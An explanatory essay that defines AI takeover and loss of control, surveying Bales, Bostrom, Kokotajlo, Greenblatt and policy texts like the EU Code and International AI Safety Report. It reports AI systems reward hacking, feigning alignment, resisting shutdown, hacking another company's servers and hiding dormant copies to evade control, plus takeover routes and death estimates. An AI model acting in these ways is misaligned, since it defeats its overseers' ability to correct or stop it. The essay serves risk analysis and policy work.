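# Could advanced AI take over by force or by intellect, and what should count as a takeover?

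## What does it mean to ask whether AI could take over?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems actively gain power and, as a result, people lose power over their own lives or over the course of civilisation. Novelists and film-makers have mostly imagined it as a war against robots. Researchers have more often written about software that out-plans its makers, and some worry about a slow transfer of work and decisions to machines without any attack.

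"Could AI take over?" combines four questions, and writers who answer one can seem to have answered the rest. The first is who gains power. If a junta captures a capital with autonomous drones, the junta rules afterwards. The AI system would rule if the drones' control system stopped obeying its owners and held the capital for its own purposes. The second question is how power changes hands. The third is what happens to humanity, which might go extinct, be subjugated, or live comfortably with no say in anything important. The fourth is whether people can reverse the result.

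The four answers vary independently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents after which people could regain control at extreme cost from those after which they never could, and notes that permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might survive indefinitely at the margins. Conversely, a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still end with the AI systems switched off and control recovered. Much disagreement about AI risk arises because authors fix some of the four answers in advance. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, considers only dangers intrinsic to certain AI systems, not malicious misuse or human error. That limit is sensible for a short review, but it means the conclusions hardly apply to the junta.

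### Force and intellect

A takeover is military if AI overcomes human resistance by force or a credible threat of force, regardless of who made or first owned the weapons. It is intellectual if AI gains control through better planning, invention, hacking or persuasion, without first defeating people by force.

Many imagined takeovers combine force and intellect. A workable rule is to classify each case by the route that finally overcomes human resistance. Suppose an AI system invents a weapon against which no army has a defence, gets a factory to build it, and threatens to use it unless governments surrender. If they surrender, the takeover is military, because they gave in to avoid what the weapon would do to them. This holds even though the system relied mostly on invention and nobody fired a shot. The takeover would also be military if the system talked the guards of an existing arsenal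 into handing over control of it and the rest of the world then yielded to the arsenal. It would be intellectual if the system instead sold harmless inventions, grew rich, and used money and argument to gain influence in every ministry until opposition was hopeless.

Without a rule like this, every AI takeover would count as a takeover by intellect, because whatever an AI system does begins as computation. Evidence about armies, factories and drones would then seem irrelevant, even though we need it to judge whether a system could win by force. The rule's drawback is that it obscures how much planning and invention a military victory might take.

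Dividing arguments into force and intellect is a simple way to sort them, but it isn't an established classification. Gruetzemacher sorts cases first by whether people can regain control, then by whether an AI system intends to undermine it ("adversarial" loss of control) or the loss has structural causes such as overdependence ("accidental"). Bales and colleagues sort by the source of AI's advantage. A system might be "supercapable", meaning far better than people at tasks useful for gaining power; capable systems might be very numerous, since software is cheap to copy; or people might voluntarily hand over power because the systems do useful work. These categories don't correspond to force and intellect. Bales and colleagues suggest that a supercapable system might run misinformation campaigns or profit from the stock market, which would serve the intellectual route, or develop new military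 technologies, which would serve the route of force. Their example of a voluntary handover is a military that gives AI control of its drones. There is no resistance to overcome at that moment, and a transfer that never meets resistance belongs to neither route.

### Why an AI system might seek power

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bales and colleagues explain how it can arise in reinforcement learning, which trains a system without specifying how to do the task. A reward signal scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. The designer can get the reward wrong. Developers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Even with a correct reward, a system can learn a goal that fits the training environment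 but fails elsewhere. Another system, trained to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so in environments that had no monsters. Both failures were harmless, but developers may not foresee the equivalent failure in a far more capable system before they deploy it.

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from interference because these help with almost any aim. The usual argument for expecting AI to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It would benefit from staying switched on and from having money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious,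 resent people or enjoy ruling.

The argument that AI could take over starts from the claim that some advanced systems will have goals, including some that nobody intended. Power will help the systems achieve these goals, so they will seek it, and some will get it through greater skill, through greater numbers or because people give it to them. People will then compete with the systems for resources and may try to correct them or shut them down, which gives the systems a reason to disempower people. Developers might still deploy such systems because they dismiss the danger or fear losing a race to a rival company or state. They might also be fooled by "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once deployed. The argument applies equally whether a misaligned system would take over by force or by intellect.

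Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. Steven Pinker (2015) points out that people design these systems and can regulate them, and that a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues grant that this is reasonable in principle, but reply that it assumes developers can foresee misaligned behaviour. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue that a system with general intelligence in the full sense could reflect on its goals and would not keep a monstrous one. But intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that advanced AI needs goals of its own, while Joseph Carlsmith (2022) thinks that goal-directed systems are so useful for complex tasks that developers will build them on purpose, or that training will produce them unintentionally. The subgoals also need to be assessed separately.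 Peter Salib, for instance, argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals.

The objection that does most damage, to my reader's likely first version of the argument at least, comes from Ben Goertzel (2015).

On his view, showing that power would be useful for most conceivable goals settles little, because human intentions, training materials and technical limits all constrain the goals that real systems will end up with. The question is whether power is useful for those goals. Bales and colleagues agree, and they apply the same objection to Dmitri Gallow's partly negative results about instrumental convergence, which assume an AI system whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. They consider the whole debate unsettled and advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather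 than proof.

### The idea from Butler to Bostrom

People worried about machines taking over before computers existed. Samuel Butler published his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. In a later preface, he traced it to "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published under the name Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper, *The Press*, on 13 June 1863. One of the novel's imaginary authors argues that machines evolve and that people already spend their lives tending them. The machines never take control in the book, by force or by intellect, but Butler pictured people depending on them.

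Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control, but he gave a different reason. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951, he observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded. Turing's reason was superior intellect, and he did not describe how the machines would gain control.

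*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how people could come to depend on machines that outperform them and act too fast to supervise. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that a machine can produce things people did not put into it. Draughts programs that learned from the record of their games could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener expected such machines to cause trouble through their speed, because people might have a working off-switch and not learn in time that they should use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because the body does not signal its own position. He also expected trouble from badly stated purposes, and warned that the purpose put into a machine had better be the one we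 really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory set to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a learning machine trained on war games to run a push-button war could win on points even if the nation did not survive. The war example involves weapons but is not a takeover by force, because the machine follows rules that people wrote badly and overcomes no human opposition.

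The statistician Irving John Good was more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that the machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow from intellect alone.

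David Chalmers (2010) later stated that an intelligence explosion requires increases in intelligence to always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If I(t) is the intelligence available at time t and C(t) the design capacity, then C(t) = a × I(t) for some positive constant a. Bales and colleagues doubt that this relation is well defined. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, like finishing places in a race, then multiplying them by a has no meaning. Each gain in intelligence might also add less design capacity than the one before. But they note that the relation need only hold for enough steps to reach systems far beyond human level, and that each step could take years of trial and error.

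Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist, considered intellect and force together. His magazine article *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997) predicted that human dominance would soon end. In an interview with Christopher, *Kevin Warwick*, he reasoned that people dominate the earth through intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", so something more intelligent and more powerful would probably take control. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) added that arms races would push armies to give their robots more and more autonomy. The argument's weak point is that for much of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes his conclusion close to true by definition.

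Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument the form that most philosophers now discuss. In his scenario, the danger comes from superior intellect. A system behaves well while it is weak, gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for world domination), and may then disempower people to stop them from interfering. It could do so with or without force, so the scenario could be a takeover by force or by intellect.

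### AI systems in late 2026

In January 2024, Bales and colleagues' examples of impressive AI were systems that won strategy games, passed standardised tests and helped to write code. In the summer of 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) found an unexpected way to communicate with each other, got onto the internet and hacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, over several days. Hacking and coordination are tools for taking over by intellect, but breaking into one company's servers falls far short of trying to rule people. Gruetzemacher cites laboratory research in which AI systems schemed, pretended to share their developers' aims and resisted shutdown, and on that basis considers loss of control a legitimate concern for policymakers. These experiments show how systems behave in situations that researchers set up,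 but not how often they would behave that way elsewhere or whether they could keep any control they gained.

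## What counts as an AI takeover?

OpenAI's agents took no power away from humanity when they hacked Hugging Face. An AI system could gain far more money, weapons or computing power than they did, and people might still run the world. An argument that AI will take over therefore has to explain why people would lose power as AI becomes powerful. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that writers on the subject have neglected this step.

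Bales counts only active seizures of power by AI systems as takeovers. This excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for itself, or where AI makes the world too complex for anyone to understand or steer. Both would disempower people, and Bales takes both seriously.

### Power to act and power over people

Bales uses Joseph Carlsmith's definition of power, which is roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computers and energy technology. This is "power to", the capacity to do a wide range of things. According to the usual argument, AI systems will seek this kind of power. "Power over" is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

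The difference between power to act and power over others matters because one party can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients, now healthy, can do more as well. Only illegitimate power over others has to come at somebody's expense. The prediction that AI systems will gain power is about power to act, so it doesn't by itself show that people will lose out. A sound argument for that conclusion needs to show either that AI systems would use their power to control people, or that they would gain or use it in ways that leave people with less.

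Bales then separates three forms of disempowerment. Domination means being under illegitimate power. Some power over others is legitimate. In an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, a good basketball coach picks the team and sets the training with the players' consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the course of civilisation. Writers on takeover mostly have this form in mind, including Holden Karnofsky, who writes of AI "defeating" humanity. A human dictator of the whole world would dominate nearly everyone but would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, since a human would still be making the decisions.

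### What each loss would require

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing. Even then, each form of disempowerment depends on a further condition.

To actively dominate people, AI systems would need a reason to control them. Human labour might be useful to them, and people left to themselves might switch a system off or build a rival. But these reasons apply only within a limited range of ability. A weak system could not control people, and a very strong one would do the work better itself and have little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between a Goldilocks zone. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through it. But the zone may not exist, if any system able to overpower humanity would already be too capable to need its labour or fear its resistance.

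The control must also be illegitimate, and philosophers disagree about when it is. Suppose an AI system grows rich and pays people well to serve its ends. This is domination on one view that Allen discusses, because the system does not use its power for the workers' benefit, but not on another view, because the workers do benefit. Bales favours the stricter view. The disagreement disappears if the system forces people to work, so the case for domination is simplest where force gets better results than trade. Robert Sparrow goes further and objects to AI systems being able to control people, even if they never do. Bales grants that very capable systems in charge of armies and economies would probably dominate people in Sparrow's sense, but he concentrates on active control because he sees room for doubt there.

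An AI system could employ people or protect itself from them without incapacitating them. It could leave its workers free to live well, and it could keep only a few dangerous technologies out of human hands, much as governments do now. The danger of incapacitation grows if a system's goals are broad, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that should make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, with one that should advise on a single trade in the next minute. For the first system, more human labour would always be better, and even slight interference would reduce what it could make. It might also incapacitate people without controlling them, by taking the land, energy and materials that they live on. This could happen even if people were neither useful nor threatening to it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's extreme version, the system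 takes the atoms in human bodies.

Disenfranchisement also depends mainly on AI systems having broad goals, because a system that aims only to give advice on one trade would gain little from controlling civilisation. But if seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of systems with modest goals might do it anyway and share the gains. People could also be disenfranchised without losing much else. Bales imagines humanity keeping Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. The systems might leave Earth alone because they have some concern for people, or because people have weapons that would survive a first strike and do too much damage for Earth to be worth taking. Humanity would have a flourishing civilisation but no influence over nearly everything that happened elsewhere. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

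Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture systems far more capable than people, with unbounded goals. If they are right, Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the question unsettled.

The cases suggest that an AI would need extreme power to cause some losses of human control, but not others. To take every important decision away from eight billion people, and to keep them from taking it back, a system or an alliance of systems would have to withstand every army, government and rival AI. Incapacitating people can take much less power. A system that could not govern a single town could still wreck harvests and power grids, leaving hundreds of millions of people unable to feed themselves. The famine would be a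 catastrophe but not a takeover, because the system would not be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

Another difficulty is that many systems with modest goals could together use up what people need. Bales acknowledges this but reasonably sets such cases aside because they would need a paper of their own. His conclusion is therefore limited to single systems and groups that act together, while human disempowerment may not require any one AI system to be very powerful.

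### A decisive lead and a single ruler

Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage requires the ability to achieve complete world domination, though a system could have that ability and never use it. Whether a system has the advantage also depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a would-be ruler may also have to be safe from all later attacks. An AI system that destroyed both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

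Even in hindsight, it is hard to say who has had such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants considered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, since a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others objected that imported diseases had done much of the damage and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied some years later that an AI system would also have local help. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the system advised one side and somehow ended up in charge.

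The group also discussed America's monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945. One participant thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities immediately. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, roughly estimated how large a lead an AI project would need for it to be decisive. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At 10,000 times, it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought a lead would most plausibly become decisive through a fast change that took others by surprise. For example, if AI research capacity suddenly turned out to be worth most of the world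 economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

Whoever had the lead would still have to use it, which the United States did not do when it had one. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back from exploiting a lead would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might not be.

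A successful bid for domination would create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or, because Bostrom uses "agency" broadly, a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing people's security that they hardly noticed it.

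The concept of a singleton therefore doesn't settle whether AI is in charge or whether people are worse off. Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races that independent states cannot stop. A bad one would ruin all of civilisation, because no healthier rival would exist to overtake it or shelter its refugees, and with enough surveillance it might last for ever. An AI takeover could also happen without producing a singleton. For example, a dozen AI systems might divide the planet among themselves and compete for centuries, with people having no say.

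### When it is too late to act

In *The date of AI takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo says the obvious meaning of takeover is that one or more AI systems have firm political control of the world, ordering people about and monopolising violence. He argues that this is the wrong event to plan around. Someone choosing a career in AI safety needs to know how long they have to make a difference, and that time might run out years before any AI system takes control. He uses "point of no return" for the moment when they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk.

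He gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI agent safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and there isn't time to convince rival developers of the danger. The rivals will release unaligned systems, and only another unaligned system could oppose them. In the second, AI systems are weak and specialised but make so much money that it is politically impossible to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and powerful factions use it until debate is so tribal that no government or company will take AI risk seriously.

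Nobody has seized power in any of these situations, but a takeover will come, assuming nothing can now prevent it. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about existential risk in general, using the example of climate change, where the harm may come long after the time to avert it. A drawback of dating a takeover to the point of no return is that nobody can observe when that point passes. If a researcher unexpectedly solved alignment the following year, it would turn out not to have been the point of no return.

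A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that influence fades continuously, so its loss has no single date. Whether it is too late also depends on the response available, since it can be too late for a research programme but still early enough for a treaty. Another commenter said that if nobody can align AI at all, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage made his ideas public. Kokotajlo's post had already allowed that control might slip away over several years, or might have been doing so for some time. It also tied the idea to a particular group of people and their influence, but still referred to "the date".

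The objection is right about the date, but the practical advice still holds. Each way of reducing the risk has its own deadline, usually before any visible seizure of power, and a plan that takes effect after its deadline is useless. Forecasters can estimate deadlines for particular measures, such as the last year in which governments could realistically agree to limit the largest training runs, without assuming that everything is lost at once.

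### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. Gruetzemacher notes that permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, and a war that people started and fought with AI weapons could in principle kill everyone and leave no human or machine in power. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, whereas Bales sets it aside. Dung's usage makes sense because the dead have no influence, unless AI systems happen to carry out a plan that people left behind. It becomes a problem when readers mistake an argument that people will lose power for an argument that they will all die.

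Existential catastrophe includes extinction and, under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, anything else that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth for desirable development. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, and they allow that people might be permanently disempowered while remaining prosperous. A catastrophe is existential only if humanity could not recover from it. If people overthrew an AI government after ten terrible years and rebuilt, that would still count as a takeover, but not as an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe could also happen without an AI takeover. A dictator might use AI to make his regime permanent, or gradual disempowerment might leave people with no way back.

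In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems, under no human group's control, seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where they acquire that power through deals with people that they largely honour. If a takeover happened, he guesses that the expected death toll would be about half of the people alive and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative.

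The estimate combines three causes of death. First, the systems might kill people to win or keep power, and failed attempts by other systems might kill many more. Second, the systems might have a motive to harm people as such, which he considers unlikely. Third, systems that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, killing people as a side effect. He analyses this third cause most closely and gives it a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. Adding the other causes raises the chance of extinction to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

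These numbers would be much higher if Greenblatt did not expect keeping people alive to be so easy for the systems. He thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a tiny motive to spare people could be enough. He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%, whether because the systems care slightly about people or because someone else who cares would compensate them. He allows a 20% chance that the motive would be too weak to help, for example because the systems were competing in an industrial race or were too impatient to wait. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of just under 70% that a small motive exists and is strong enough to make the systems spare people.

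Readers disputed both factors. One put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make death from industrial growth the normal result. Another commenter on the notes argued that a slight preference doesn't get a slight share of the budget: someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. And a billionth of all reachable resources might still be a whole galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that billionth, and that people often show it, since hardly anyone, even among utilitarians, would kill everybody on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That explains what he means, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a misaligned system, and the 85% depends on that expectation. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* agreed with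 Greenblatt that the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was nearer 50% than 99%, but none of the estimates here comes from data.

Some writers hold that a takeover need not be bad. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, treats takeover as broader than existential risk, because an AI takeover could in theory increase humanity's potential. Bales points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs morally from a democracy's. He adds that if AI systems came to have moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence, but he does not think it follows that people should want to create such systems. Sparrow objects to the whole idea of a benign takeover, on the grounds that people with a kind master still have a master.

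### Three invented outcomes

Which cases count as a takeover depends on the definition. In the first of three hypothetical worlds, a misaligned AI system has forced every government to hand over power. It governs permanently, and people are safe, well fed and free in their private lives, but they have no say in public affairs. In the second, an AI system captures an army and conquers several countries. Hundreds of thousands of people die before a coalition shuts the system down a year later, and the region recovers. In the third, no AI system can conquer anything yet, but several developers will soon release systems that can and will, and nobody can stop them.

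| Definition | Comfortable AI government | Regional war, then shutdown | Nothing yet, but too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active domination (Bales) | Yes, unless a real benefit makes power legitimate | Yes, in the region, for a year | Not yet |
| Incapacitation (Bales) | No | Yes, for many in the region | No |
| Disenfranchisement of humanity (Bales) | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Yes | No | Not yet |
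| Singleton (Bostrom) | Yes | No | No |
| Point of no return (Kokotajlo) | Passed | Not passed | Passed |
| Seizure of effectively all power (Greenblatt) | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Yes | No | Not yet |

Of the three worlds, only the war involves an AI system killing anyone, and by most of these definitions it is not a takeover. Someone who cares mainly about deaths would do better to estimate deaths directly. The comfortable government is a takeover by almost every definition, though some people might choose it over the governments they have. Whether it is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense depends on what the system does with the long-term future, which the description does not specify.

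### What a definition needs in a risk argument

An estimate of the probability of takeover should specify who would hold power afterwards. Greenblatt does this by excluding AI systems that a human group controls. Without that condition, an estimate would mix takeovers by misaligned systems with coups by people, which have different causes and call for different precautions.

A definition also needs a threshold. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group may keep control of a situation when another has lost it. The people of the conquered region lost control for a year, but humanity as a whole did not. "Effectively all power" and "world domination" set the threshold very high, while "significantly less influence" sets it low enough that some readers may think the world has already passed it. Forecasters who use different thresholds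 cannot safely combine their numbers. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction applies to takeovers in his narrow sense. Multiplying it by someone else's probability of takeover, under a definition that also includes takeover through honest trade, would overstate the risk of extinction, because people seem more likely to survive that kind of takeover.

A test of reversibility should specify a time limit and the means allowed, because permanence is difficult to forecast and impossible to verify. People can usefully argue about whether humanity could remove the AI systems within 50 years, by any means it would then have, and how many people would die in the process. The answer distinguishes the regional war from the comfortable government more clearly than the number of soldiers involved does.

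The definition of an AI takeover should not depend on whether the result is bad. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 20% chance that AI systems will end up governing the world against people's will, and that half of those governments would be benign. If only one forecaster counts the benign governments as takeovers, that forecaster will report 20% and the other will report 10%. They may then argue about AI even though they disagree only about the meaning of "takeover".

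## What do laws and official reports mean by "loss of control"?

In AI policy, "loss of control" means AI systems operating outside human control. People use the term for far more than takeovers, and it can cover anything from a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails to permanent rule by machines. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". Lawmakers have begun to attach duties to it, so its meaning affects what companies have to assess and report.

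### The official definitions

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess four "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ...". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a company that can switch a model off at any moment but cannot get it to follow instructions dependably has lost control in this sense.

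The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition. It describes hypothetical scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining it. Most of these scenarios would require some systems to have abilities well beyond those of 2025 and to use them to undermine human control, either by design or because of a technical fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) changed the second half of the definition. In the wording Gruetzemacher quotes, "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

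American lawmakers have used the term in two ways. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models must identify, respond to and report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare these uses with the EU's.

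Under the senators' definition, an AI system is out of control if it acts against its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, alters its safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that nobody intended, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". On a literal reading, only the last item requires harm, so a program that answers in French after its user asked for English is out of control. But "otherwise" could also mean that everything on the list has to be harmful to humanity. The Department of Energy would need to choose a reading before estimating how likely loss of control is, since on the literal one the probability is practically 1.

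### Where the definitions disagree

Some definitions refer to oversight rather than control. Stix and colleagues quote a RAND report on emergency preparedness that describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI. Overseeing a system means watching and checking what it does, while controlling it means being able to change what it does. A company that could stop its agents at any time but never reads their logs has control without oversight, and Wiener's warning about people using off-switches too late applies to it. Engineers who can follow every step of a program but can't stop it have only oversight.

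Definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. Some researchers expect loss of control once AI becomes more intelligent than people, others reserve it for superintelligence, and Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The senators' bill sets no minimum. The 2026 report falls in between. Its scenarios would need systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the report judged, in Computer Weekly's summary, that AI systems could not yet create such scenarios and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might.

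The two editions of the international report differ on regaining control. The 2025 wording depends on whether people know of a clear way to do it at the time, while the 2026 wording depends on how costly it would actually be, which people may only learn afterwards. Suppose a rogue system runs in data centres across a continent, and engineers know they can stop it by cutting the power for a month. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because the path to regaining control is clear. The 2026 wording includes it because a month without electricity is extremely costly. Now suppose nobody can see how to stop a system until, a week later, a junior engineer finds a simple and inexpensive way. The 2025 wording covers the case during that week, but the 2026 wording never does.

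Under the later wording, loss of control also depends on how well people have prepared. Gruetzemacher notes that preparation can make recovery costly rather than impossible, for instance if people keep a physical means of shutting down power plants quickly. Two countries could therefore face the same AI system, behaving the same way, and only one would have lost control permanently.

By contrast, the Code does not require a loss of control to be hard to reverse. Its safety chapter treats irreversibility as one of several features that can contribute to a systemic risk. The essential features are that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

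Definitions also differ on whose control counts. If criminals steal a model and run it themselves, its developer has lost control of it, but it is not outside "anyone's" control, because the thieves have it. Both editions of the international report would therefore leave this case out. The Code probably would too, since the thieves are humans who can direct the model and shut it down. A definition based on the developer's control would include it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses such a definition, under which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

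### Active and passive loss of control

The international report also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, as Uuk and colleagues explain, an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight, either through unintended behaviour or because someone designed it to. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competition leaves little choice. The decisions then become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is no longer practical.

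Suppose every large bank lets AI systems decide whom it lends to, because banks that do so earn more. Ten years later, no employee can work out why the systems refused a loan, and switching them off would stop all lending. The systems have never resisted anyone, but regaining control would be extremely costly, so the case fits the 2026 definition. It is not a takeover as Bales uses the word, because the systems did not seize anything.

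Gruetzemacher's distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control is close to the report's, but his accidental category is wider. It includes AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene, and systems that compete for energy or money until they exhaust what a society depends on. These cases don't fit well into either of the report's two forms, because they can happen even if nobody trusts the systems too much and the systems aren't trying to escape oversight.

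Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial losses of control. For accidental losses, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic interventions like the trading halts on stock exchanges, because cutting the links between the systems stops the trouble. An adversarial system would adapt to whatever people did. It might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and wait until people relaxed their restrictions, so he recommends planned escalation, followed by a search for whatever remains of the system before normal service resumes. An emergency team that mistook an adversarial system for an accident could reset the circuit breakers and restore the system's network access.

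Evidence about one form may be of little use for judging the other. Laboratory tests of whether models deceive their developers are relevant to active loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues exclude the passive form from their review of such tests. A model that never deceived anyone could still contribute to passive loss of control, as in the banks' case.

### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to work out what researchers mean by loss of control by looking at the scenarios they describe. They searched 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions: the Code's, the senators', the 2025 international report's and the Singapore Consensus's. The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities, and its wording is close to the report's.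 Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Of these 12, four end in human extinction, two end in engineered pandemics, and two end in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

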